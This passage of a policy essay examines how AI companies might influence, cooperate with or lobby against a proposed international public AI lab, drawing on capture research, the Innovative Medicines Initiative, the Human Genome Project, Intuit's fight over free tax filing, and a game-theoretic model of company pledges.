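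Finally, the lab may depend on a company it cannot replace. If only one company can train the next model, delegates have a reason to avoid offending it, even if it never threatens them. They may drop a request for more testing because they expect the company to object. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since there would be no open disagreement to record.

### What research on AI policy has found

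Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and withholding or selecting information in 9. Experts in 7 interviews mentioned the prestige of technology executives and engineers, which can make officials more willing to accept their views.

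Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules, or none, whereas the traditional theory of capture emphasises strict rules that keep out new competitors. None of them thought that companies were trying to influence the structure of the bodies that govern AI. This is only mildly reassuring for a joint lab, because no such lab existed at the time.

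Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They studied only US policy and warn that capture in international institutions may look very different. Their figures reflect the kinds of influence that experts notice, which may not be the kinds that change the most decisions.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. This gives a broader picture than 17 interviews,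 but the articles covered events where companies and governments were arguing about rules, so many examples were to be expected. The count also does not show how often companies changed the result.

Both studies are about governments that regulate companies. A joint lab would also spend public money on research that companies might want to use, and medicine has a closer precedent for that.

### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

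The European Commission and the drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, set up the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) to fund medical research. Its first phase, from 2008 to 2013, had a budget of €2 billion, and its second had almost €3.3 billion. The EU provided half of each. Companies provided most of the rest, largely as staff time and laboratory work. One official reason for spending public money was to support research that the market neglected.

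Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *More private than public* (2020) that the companies controlled the choice of research. The Commission and EFPIA each had five seats on IMI's board, but EFPIA had led the drafting of the research strategy. Seven specialised groups then developed the topics for which scientists could seek funding. In some of these groups, company representatives outnumbered the Commission's officials or the independent scientists by up to 20 to one.

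IMI also had a scientific committee and a group representing national governments. An official evaluation, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, found that these two bodies had "no significant influence" on IMI's activities. The evaluation also called the agenda-setting "too much top-down industry driven". A member of the scientific committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that a useful project would not happen if no company was willing to match its public funding.

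To see how this affected the research, Corporate Europe Observatory compared IMI's projects with 25 priority areas that the World Health Organization had listed in 2013. It found no projects on hearing loss, newborn babies or severe bleeding after childbirth, and almost nothing on malaria or HIV. The comparison is rather crude because it relied on keyword searches of project descriptions. For example, a search for "ischaemic heart disease" found nothing, although IMI had three projects on cardiovascular disease. IMI also funded work on Ebola, which offers companies little profit, though critics thought it did too little and started too late.

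The Commission replied that EFPIA had developed the strategy with Commission officials, and that the strategy fully matched the priorities of the EU and the World Health Organization. IMI's board pointed out that the Commission held half the votes, so nothing could pass without its agreement. Companies told the official evaluators that they deserved a large role in choosing topics because they were paying half the cost.

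EFPIA called the report a biased misrepresentation that ignored what IMI had achieved. It listed results from more than 100 projects, including 69 new drug targets, 35 of them validated, and eight clinical trial networks with more than 1,885 sites across Europe.

These results suggest that IMI did a lot of useful science, but the complaint was about who chose that science, and the official evaluation largely supports the critics on that point. The Commission's reply about votes is also incomplete, because holding half the votes let it block a project but not make a company contribute to one. An AI lab would have the same problem if its private partners could choose which programmes to fund. It could avoid this by asking for cash that its management could spend on anything. Companies may oppose this, as EFPIA opposed compulsory cash contributions to IMI's successor.

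IMI limited itself to "pre-competitive" research, meaning work on shared tools and data. Its director told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody could define this category exactly, because it changed over time. In practice it covered whatever the large companies were willing to do together, which could include a small company's main business. In AI, Google and OpenAI might be willing to share software for testing models, but a start-up that sells such software would then be competing with a public lab. EFPIA had said that some IMI projects replicated work that companies "would have had to do anyway". A joint lab should therefore ask what research its partners would do without it, to avoid spending public money on work they would have paid for themselves.

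### When to release a model

No one has run a commercial joint lab and a purely public one side by side, so a comparison has to rely on their incentives and on experience elsewhere. Belfield argues that competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release models quickly, and that companies do not suffer all the harm if something goes wrong.

Suppose a finished model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and three more months of testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 billion. The delay would cost the company that sells the model $0.9 billion in profit and cost its users $1 billion in lost benefits, so society would gain a net $0.6 billion by waiting. But if the company could never pay more than $20 billion in compensation, the testing would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.1 billion, so it would do better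 financially by releasing the model immediately.

Delays are particularly damaging in AI because models become outdated quickly. If a company's model is six months ahead of the free alternatives, a three-month delay halves that lead. A partner that had paid for the model in order to sell it would have a strong reason to argue that the existing tests were good enough.

A lab funded only by states would lose no sales by delaying a release, and its members would have to deal with much of the damage from a bad one. But those states might be too cautious. Ministers can expect blame for a release that causes harm, but few people will notice the patients who would have benefited from a medical model that stayed in testing another year. States can also be in a hurry. Belfield expects a national project to face pressure to deploy quickly to gain an advantage over other countries, and thinks an allied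 project would face less pressure because its lead would be clearer.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes three stages of release that depend on how dangerous the lab's models have become. The lab would publish the weights of its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to trusted companies in return for funding, and sell only access to the most dangerous. This order makes sense for safety, but it would give a lab short of money a financial reason to judge its models too dangerous to publish. Publishing a model earns nothing, while the Centre expects that selling access could bring in more than the research programmes need.

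The best protection against both kinds of bias is probably to let an outside regulator make the final decision. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually authorise the release of high-risk models based on independent tests. If this applied to a joint lab as well as to companies, neither the lab's partners nor its member governments could approve a release simply because they needed one. The regulator would need its own experts, and it would have to be independent of those governments.

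### What to publish

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that company researchers generally have no obligation to share what they find. It compares technology companies with the tobacco and asbestos industries, which concealed evidence of harm for decades. A joint lab could have a similar conflict if it discovered a serious fault in a partner's product. The partner might object that publishing the details would help criminals. That could well be true, but the lab would have to judge whether it was the real reason for the objection.

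IMI had problems with openness even inside the partnership. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Commission officials were still complaining in 2018 that they could not get research results from the EU's joint undertakings. The agreements on who could use each IMI project's results were also confidential. A public partner would struggle to insist on publication without knowing what results exist.

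Commercial interests do not always favour secrecy, however. A company that sells chips or rents out data centres gains from free models, because people need hardware to run them. AMD and Schwarz Digits, two of the private partners in the European Future AI Initiative, are in this position, and they might support open publication more strongly than some governments do. A partner that sells access to its own models would have the opposite interest. The lab should look at what each partner sells before deciding how much influence over publication to give it.

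A state-funded lab has no product to protect but may keep secrets for military reasons. Belfield warns that secrecy makes it harder to check whether a threat is real. During the Cold War, secrecy contributed to American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which encouraged an arms race. A secretive AI lab might similarly convince its members that a rival was about to overtake them, and few outsiders could examine the evidence.

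The Centre for Future Generations recommends that the lab be open by default and keep secrets only for security reasons. A programme that hid information for any other reason could be shut down. This rule would prevent companies from using commercial confidentiality as an excuse, but they could still describe a commercial secret as a security risk. Someone outside the programme would therefore have to review each security claim.

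### Safety work that earns nothing

Some safety research, such as work on reliability, pays for itself because banks and hospitals want it. Other research, such as a study of whether a future model might deceive the people who run it, has no obvious buyer. A company would also gain little by paying for better safety tests if its competitors could use them for free.

IMI's experience with neglected diseases suggests that if each programme in a partnership needed matching funds from a private sponsor, reliability research would find one easily, but research on distant or unlikely dangers might not. A lab funded entirely from a common budget would have less of this problem, though partners who received a share of the profits would still prefer it to spend money on something it could sell.

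To keep the lab from drifting towards quick results, the Centre for Future Generations would reserve at least 25% of its compute and staff spending for foundational research. On the lab's proposed budget, that would be roughly €7.5–8.8 billion over three years. But the Centre counts reducing a model's factual errors as foundational research, and customers already want more accurate models, so the lab could spend the whole 25% on research that helped its partners' products and still follow the rule. The Centre also says that programmes should address problems that universities and companies are unlikely to take on alone. The rule would be much more useful if that test were applied strictly to the reserved money.

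States funding a lab without companies might be more willing to pay for unprofitable safety work, since they do not need to recover the money. But officials also have to justify their budgets, and it is hard to demonstrate the value of preventing an accident. After two critical evaluations of IMI, the Commission's research department proposed a short factsheet to show what IMI had achieved. It grew into a 21-page brochure that presented publication and citation counts as proof of IMI's value. A public AI lab might similarly favour safety research that produces many papers over slower work that would be more useful.

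### Why a lab might still want revenue

The case for commercial income is strongest when governments lose interest. The Centre for Future Generations proposes spending about €25 billion of the lab's initial budget on data centres, and notes that AI chips last around four years on average. If chips made up most of that cost, replacing them could cost up to €6 billion a year. A lab without its own income would have to ask its members for this money repeatedly, and a change of government in one large country could leave it with equipment too old to compete.

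The lab would also learn from sales whether its models were any good. If hospitals refused to pay for its medical model, it would learn of the problem sooner than it would from a committee that had approved the project. The Centre expects some income from licences and from renting out spare computing capacity, but warns that the amounts would be hard to predict.

It would make sense for the lab to spend this income on new products and pay for safety testing from guaranteed public contributions. A bad year for sales would then delay a product without reducing testing. Managers would still want their products to succeed, so some commercial pressure would remain, but the safety team's jobs would not depend on sales.

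### What states want for themselves

A lab without companies would still have members with interests of their own. The Centre for Future Generations warns that governments with much influence over funding might favour projects that help their own industries. It recommends the European Space Agency as a model, because the agency's council sets the strategy and leaves daily operations to a director general. But the agency also awards contracts to firms in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. This keeps governments willing to contribute, but the best firm for a job may be in another country. Belfield similarly expects politics to affect where in the United States an allied project would build its data centres.

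The pursuit of military advantage could distort the lab's work more seriously than companies' interests. Forethought hopes that a joint lab with no close competitors would feel less pressure to develop dangerous military applications, and could favour uses of AI with less economic or military value. This depends on the lab's members wanting the same thing. Forethought's draft treaty would require a two-thirds majority to set limits on the principles the AI must follow. These limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Companies might support such limits, since a model that secretly favoured the American government would be hard to sell in Europe or Japan.

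Other groups would also try to influence a public body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies. These groups could all lobby the regulator, and they could also ask their governments to keep a joint lab from building models that do their work. Technology companies would oppose such requests for selfish reasons, but their opposition might benefit the public.

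### Which safeguards would work?

Non-voting shares prevent companies from outvoting states, but companies would still have their technical knowledge and their desire for profit. They may also have some bargaining power. Under Forethought's proposal, the lab would sell shares in stages, so a company that disliked the lab's plans could refuse to buy the next batch. If the lab needed that money for its next training run, the company would have considerable influence over it. Governments could reduce this influence by promising to buy any shares that companies did not want.

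In theory, advisory seats let a lab hear from companies without giving them control, but advisory roles can carry very different amounts of influence. At IMI, the board could ignore the scientific committee's advice, while the company-dominated groups that drafted the funding topics had great influence. Letting companies comment on proposals but not write them would help, as would publishing their comments and the lab's replies. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that two independent expert boards report directly to the member states, so that delegates could get a second opinion on what companies and the lab's staff told them.

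Rules on conflicts of interest could require staff to sell shares in AI companies and to wait before joining a contractor they had supervised. Paying 50 departing specialists $1.2 million each to wait a year would cost the lab $60 million, about half a per cent of the annual budget proposed for the European lab. Such rules would do little about shared assumptions. Someone who has spent ten years at a frontier company may sincerely believe larger models are the best way forward, and many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures could not do much about this kind of influence. Very strict rules would also drive away the experienced people the lab most needed.

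Hiring several contractors makes each of them easier to replace. It also improves the lab's information, because one company can point out that another's estimate is too high. However, the contractors would share some interests. They would probably all prefer larger training runs and fewer restrictions on using the results, so their separate recommendations could all be wrong in the same direction.

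Public ownership of results would stop a company from withdrawing a model or suppressing an inconvenient discovery. It would not affect which research the lab did, and the company's engineers would still know things they had never written down. Public ownership would also achieve little if the lab sold exclusive rights to the results, so member states would need to limit such sales or at least publish their terms.

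The in-house engineers a lab needs to supervise a contractor would probably also be its best protection against capture. They could propose alternatives to the contractor's plans and take over some of the work if it left. But recruiting them may be difficult. Auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 after missing its recruitment target, according to the Centre for Future Generations. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrators and the rarity of the specialists it needed. Contractors would also want to hire a joint lab's engineers, so the lab would need rules on conflicts of interest. The engineers might come to want large, exciting projects for their own sake, which is a reason to keep the outside advisers.

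Since companies gain influence in different ways under each of the five roles, a lab would need different safeguards for each:

| Role | Risk of capture | Commercial pressure on the lab | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Fairly low, though staff from companies bring their assumptions and chip suppliers keep some influence | Low unless the lab sells its own models; states' interests matter more | Independent advisers and a regulator outside the lab |
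| Absorption | High at first, because the company's former managers know the work best | High if the lab keeps the company's customers, otherwise low | New outside managers, and a ban on staff holding shares in AI companies |
| Contractor | High if only one company can do the work | Moderate for a fixed fee, high if the company can sell the results | In-house technical staff and a second contractor |
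| Supplier | Moderate for most research, high if the lab studies the supplier's own models | Mainly affects access and what the lab can publish | Several suppliers, and a contractual right to publish |
| Co-investor | High if companies choose which programmes to fund, moderate if they give unrestricted cash | High, because investors want a return | Unrestricted cash, non-voting shares and public funding for safety |

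## Would companies cooperate with a public lab or lobby against it?

Most of the possible roles for companies require their consent, and a lab that excluded them would still have to survive their opposition. Several company leaders have asked governments for stricter rules, and one has called for something like CERN. But a company can sincerely want stricter rules and still oppose a public lab, because rules that bind every company may leave each with roughly the customers it had before, while a public lab might take those customers away.

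### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closer than most company statements to promising to join someone else's project. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

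It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI and omits the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But two months later, the charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website. The company's June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) names the five newer principles as the guide to its work, so they probably count for more in practice than the charter.

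Even if the promise stands, most joint labs could not use it. It applies only to a project likely to reach AGI before OpenAI, so a lab a year behind the frontier would not qualify, even if OpenAI's help could put it ahead. The charter also names no outside judge of whether a project is safety-conscious, and "assisting" could mean anything from lending ten engineers to handing over every model. The promise would do little to start a merger of the leading companies, but it could help bring OpenAI into a lab that had already absorbed Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

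Altman's newer principles include a weaker statement, which a joint lab might find easier to use. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation resembles the safety stage of Brundage's pooling plan, and the other project would not have to be in the lead. But Altman does not say what would trigger such a period, and he does not say that OpenAI would stop competing.

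### Hassabis and a "CERN for AGI"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has gone further in supporting a public project. In early 2025 he said he favoured an international research collaboration on the frontier of AGI, modelled on CERN, to make the technology as safe as possible. Alongside it, he wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects, and another in which many countries would decide how to use the systems.

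Hassabis, who runs one of the largest frontier developers, expressed support for a joint lab itself. But he was describing a general idea and did not commit Google to contributing staff, models or chips. He would also need the agreement of Alphabet, which earns money from DeepMind's models. Google might find it easier to support a safety research lab, especially one that rented chips from Google, than a lab that trained a competitor to Gemini.

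In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The argument suits a company that sells AI, but it is also a reasonable objection to a single project with a monopoly. It is much weaker against a joint lab that competes with companies, since one more developer would spread power more widely.

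### What Amodei's plan would leave to companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed proposals of any frontier company's leader. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, even if that meant somewhat slower growth.

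In late November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit them.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build still better ones.
- The law would control the overall pace of frontier development.

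None of these five elements is a joint lab, but they would still restrict companies a good deal. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) says the government could block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it, and considers this close to requiring a licence to train. But companies would keep their staff, their models and the profits from any model they were allowed to sell.

Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic exists suggests that he would be reluctant to merge it into a public lab. He believes in a "race to the top", in which a company attracts good staff by adopting a responsible practice, and this pushes competitors to copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. A lab that absorbed all the frontier companies would end this competition, so to support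 one, Amodei would have to believe that public control could do more for safety than Anthropic's example does.

He is more open to cooperation between governments. In an earlier essay, according to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on AI development, access to chips and safety standards. His September plan added coordination with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. A joint lab of democracies might fit these views, but countries can coordinate their policies without one.

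Amodei's proposed speed limit could help a joint lab, though that was not its purpose. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. That is almost as long as the best open-weight model's lag in early December, so a joint lab using open models in its research would have AI assistance closer to what the companies could use.

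### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", AIAIAI.FYI reports. The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competition while appearing to restrain it. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Anthropic has a large cash reserve and already works with outside evaluators, so it could comply with Amodei's plan more easily than a new company could. Investors did not seem to think the plan would hurt Anthropic. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, although shares move for many reasons.

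Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for one mild national law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Parekh reports that Amodei wants states to be able to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that complying with it would not shield a company from liability. The companies that gain most from using AI in their research would also lose the most under the speed limit, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them.

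Anthropic has also begun to restrain itself. Parekh reports that it has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and has delayed the start of its next model's pre-training by at least six weeks. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. These steps probably required some sacrifice, so they are better evidence of sincerity than essays are. But Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. This makes sense for a company that would accept a short delay on its own but a long one only if its competitors did too.

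The companies also agree on less than some headlines suggest. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits, while *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. These reports can both be true. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which AI labs would agree on limits and put safeguards in place before raising them. Parekh points out that the plan specifies neither a role for government nor a means of enforcement. Since the companies disagree about whether the state should regulate them, they would presumably disagree even more about a public lab that competed with them.

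Sacks's reaction also suggests that any company supporting a joint lab could be accused of capture. If Anthropic helped to design a lab and then won its main contract, the accusation would be much more plausible than it is against the present plan. A company might stay quiet about a lab it privately favoured, or ask another organisation to propose it.

### Where the companies spend their political money

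OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Anthropic's spending was more than four times its 2024 total. Meta spent about $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

The sums for elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political group founded in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave personally, with his wife. The group wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models and was running for Congress. Meta put $65 million into its own political committees to support industry-friendly state candidates.

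In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An allied committee spent about $450,000 supporting Bores, so AI industry money was spent on both sides of the race.

These contests were about regulation, so they do not show which side a company would take on a joint lab. They do show that the companies would not necessarily act together, so a proposal for a lab might find a wealthy ally as well as wealthy opponents. Political spending is also small compared with a frontier company's other costs. Anthropic's $20 million was about what it spent on compute every eight hours in the second quarter of 2026, and it could afford to spend far more if a joint lab threatened its main business.

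Money does not guarantee the result. Parekh reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that governors who promised tougher rules for data centres won in several states. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, though the president would still have to sign it.

### Celera and the Human Genome Project

Two older cases show what companies did when a public body offered something close to their own product. The public side won in the first case.

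The Human Genome Project was an international effort to sequence all of human DNA, funded mainly by the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of scientific instruments, announced a company that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sell drug companies access to its database. Venter suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse instead.

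Some members of Congress wondered whether taxpayers still needed to fund the public Human Genome Project. Its supporters responded by speeding it up. The Wellcome Trust greatly increased its funding within days, and the project's leaders moved up their target date for a rough draft of the genome. They also continued to publish new data within 24 hours, so Celera could use all of it, although the public scientists could not use Celera's data.

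Talks between the two sides about working together collapsed in early 2000. Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for several years, which the public scientists would not accept. That March, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair said that the basic sequence should be freely available. Celera's shares fell by about a fifth in a day. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June, and the public project finished in 2003. Celera moved into drug development and in 2005 gave its sequence data to a public database.

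The case shows that a public project can survive a challenge from a well-funded company, and that competition can speed it up. It also shows how easily cooperation can fail over who may sell the results, a question Brundage left open in his plan. But the public project had an eight-year head start and many of the leading experts, whereas in AI the companies have both advantages.

The human genome was also a single product, so nobody could sell it for long once anyone had published it. A free AI model takes customers from a company only until the company releases a better one, which companies do often. A joint lab would therefore have to match the companies repeatedly, not just once as the Human Genome Project did.

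Perkin-Elmer backed Celera in the race to sequence the human genome, but it also sold sequencing machines to the public laboratories, so it profited whichever side was ahead. Nvidia could similarly profit by supplying both a joint AI lab and its private competitors, and perhaps Google could too. A company may therefore be willing to help a public lab even if it also supports a competitor.

### Intuit and free tax filing

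Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, was much more successful against a public rival. In 2002 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), agreed not to build a free online filing service, and in return a group of tax software companies agreed to offer free filing to most taxpayers. Only a few per cent of eligible taxpayers used the offer. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Intuit had kept its free version out of search results. The IRS dropped its promise at the end of that year, and Intuit left the scheme in 2021.

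The IRS tried its own tax-filing service, Direct File, in 2024, and about 140,000 people in 12 states used it. The following year it covered 25 states and nearly 300,000 people used it. Intuit lobbied against the service, as it had against earlier proposals. In late 2025 the Trump administration told the states that Direct File would not be available in 2026.

Intuit spends a few million dollars a year on federal lobbying, while TurboTax and its related services bring in nearly $5 billion. If the lobbying ended Direct File, the money was very well spent. But it may not have been the cause. Many Republicans already opposed giving the IRS a larger role, and the administration was cutting the agency in other ways.

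The 2002 agreement is more relevant to AI than the cancellation. The companies offered a limited public service in exchange for a promise that the government would not compete. Frontier companies could make a similar offer, such as cheap access for hospitals and universities, if member states agreed not to train their own model. This might be a good bargain for some governments, since access would cost much less than a lab. But once governments gave up the threat of competition, the companies would have less reason to keep the offer generous. Governments could protect themselves by limiting any promise to a short term and having it end automatically if too few people used the service.

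A joint lab would be harder to cancel than Direct File, because a company would have to persuade several governments. But if one member provided half the money, persuading that member might be enough. Companies would also have much less reason to lobby against a lab that did only safety research, because it would offer nothing to their customers. Direct File had few users who would miss it, so a lab would have a better chance of surviving a change of government if it produced something useful early.

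### Why a company might join

Brundage writes that the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has worked out a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. He had earlier said in a lecture that the idea is controversial because it could go against some parties' interests, but later decided that this was the wrong answer. He accepts that some versions would make AI companies' share prices collapse, but expects that many people in the industry would support other versions.

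Brundage gives four reasons why a company might take part. One is that governments might nationalise companies or regulate them out of existence if they come to see the industry as reckless, and a joint project could look like the better option. This reason only holds if companies believe the threat. With an adviser in the White House who thinks safety is up to developers, an American company has little reason at present to fear nationalisation on safety grounds. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a company might have other reasons to fear the government, but joining an international lab would not obviously protect it from demands by its own military.

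The second reason to cooperate is revenue. Governments that took AI more seriously would buy chips, electricity and secure buildings. Brundage suggests that Nvidia might also be able to sell to more countries if joint work on security made chips harder to smuggle or misuse, because governments would then have less need for export controls. This is a good reason for suppliers, but it applies to OpenAI or Anthropic only if the lab hires them or shares its earnings with them.

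Prestige could attract both companies and individuals. A company might become a "national champion" and then an international one, and its leaders could run a project of historic importance. Brundage's last reason is conviction. Companies have helped their countries in wars and pandemics, and some executives may conclude that a joint project is right. The steps that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken to slow their own work make this more believable than it was when he wrote. But executives of a listed company also have to consider its shareholders, and Anthropic's founders are unusual in having kept enough votes to ignore most of them.

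Belfield puts more weight on profit and on chips. Under his proposals, the government would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the company accepted oversight. He thinks this is practical because only five to ten companies can train frontier models, and because one to three companies control each of many steps in the chip supply chain. Governments could also make access to chips conditional on taking part in a joint lab. This would be a much stronger inducement than prestige, but only the United States and a few allies could offer it. A purely European lab would have no comparable leverage except ASML's machines, and threatening to withhold them would start a serious dispute with Washington.

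Chip makers and builders have the most to gain from a lab and the least to lose. A frontier developer that was falling behind might join eagerly to get access to better methods than its own. The leading developer would probably ask for the most in return, because it would have more to contribute than the others and less to learn from them.

### Three firms and a pledge

Companies might not join a joint lab even if they would all be better off with every company in it. An invented example with three equal firms shows why. The numbers are each firm's profit, in arbitrary units.

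| Firms that join | Each joiner earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| One | 4 | 13 |
| Two | 8 | 13 |
| Three | 11 | – |

A firm that joins alone gives away its methods and gets little in return. Firms that stay out gain because a competitor has become weaker and because they get some of the lab's results for free.

Each firm does better by staying out, whatever the other two do. If neither of them joins, it earns 10 by staying out and 4 by joining. If one joins, it earns 13 by staying out and 8 by joining. If both join, it earns 13 by staying out and 11 by joining. So nobody joins, and each firm earns 10, though each would earn 11 if all three joined.

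Brundage's conditional commitments, or assurance contracts, could change this. Suppose a pledge binds the firms only if all three sign. Each firm then earns 11 if all three sign and 10 otherwise. Signing can no longer hurt a firm and may help it, so all three have reason to sign.

However, this gives each firm a veto. The lab is worth 1 to each of the other two, so the last firm to sign could demand nearly 2 from them. The veto is a larger problem if the firms are unequal. Suppose the leader would earn 14 without a lab and 11 with one. It would need a payment of at least 3 to sign, but the other two gain only 2 between them. Governments would have to pay the rest, or the lab would not happen.

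States could remove the veto by letting the pledge take effect with two signatures. But then the third firm could stay out and earn 13, while the two that signed would earn 8 each, less than with no lab. Expecting this, neither would want to sign.

A penalty for outsiders could solve the problem, but it must exceed 2, the difference between the 13 the third firm earns by staying out and the 11 it earns by joining. Suppose losing access to the newest chips lowers an outsider's payoff by 3. Once two firms have signed, the third earns 10 outside and 11 inside, so it joins. The first two can predict this, so they can safely sign. This works only if signatures are public and the third firm can still join after the pledge takes effect. If the firms had to decide simultaneously, one that expected just one other signature would still refuse, because it would earn 8 by signing and 10 by staying out.

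The penalty would need a law or a government order, and companies could fight it first. The leader in the unequal example would lose 3 units if the law forced it to join. If each unit is worth $1 billion, it would make sense for the leader to spend up to $3 billion to stop the law, many times what the industry's largest political group raised in 2025. Governments would therefore find the penalty easier to introduce if they paired it with a payment covering most of the leader's loss. The pledge might also need an antitrust exemption.

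Brundage also suggests starting with small contributions. One company might give 1% of its compute, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on. At December 2025 levels, 1% from each of the five leading American labs would come to about 61,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number of chips in the German supercomputer Jupiter. No company would lose much at this stage if another broke its promise. Compute is also a good first contribution because a company can take it back.

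This gradual approach depends on companies expecting it to last. Suppose the three equal firms renew their membership every year, and the lab closes for good after any firm leaves. A firm that stays earns 11 a year. A firm that leaves earns 13 once and 10 a year after that. If *p* is the chance each year that the competition will continue for another year, staying pays when

11/(1 − *p*) ≥ 13 + 10*p*/(1 − *p*),

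which means that *p* must be at least two-thirds. In other words, each firm must expect the competition to last at least three years on average. A firm that believes it will build a decisive AI system within a year or two has a reason to leave just before then, when the others most need it to stay. States that wanted to rely on gradual commitments would have to start well before companies thought that the race was nearly over.

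A company might also join without really cooperating. Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the lab down while its own project caught up. He suggests that randomly chosen people with no stake in any company or country could make some of the decisions. Pledges could also ask for contributions that are easy to count, such as chip-hours, because the lab would have great difficulty telling whether a company had sent its best engineers.
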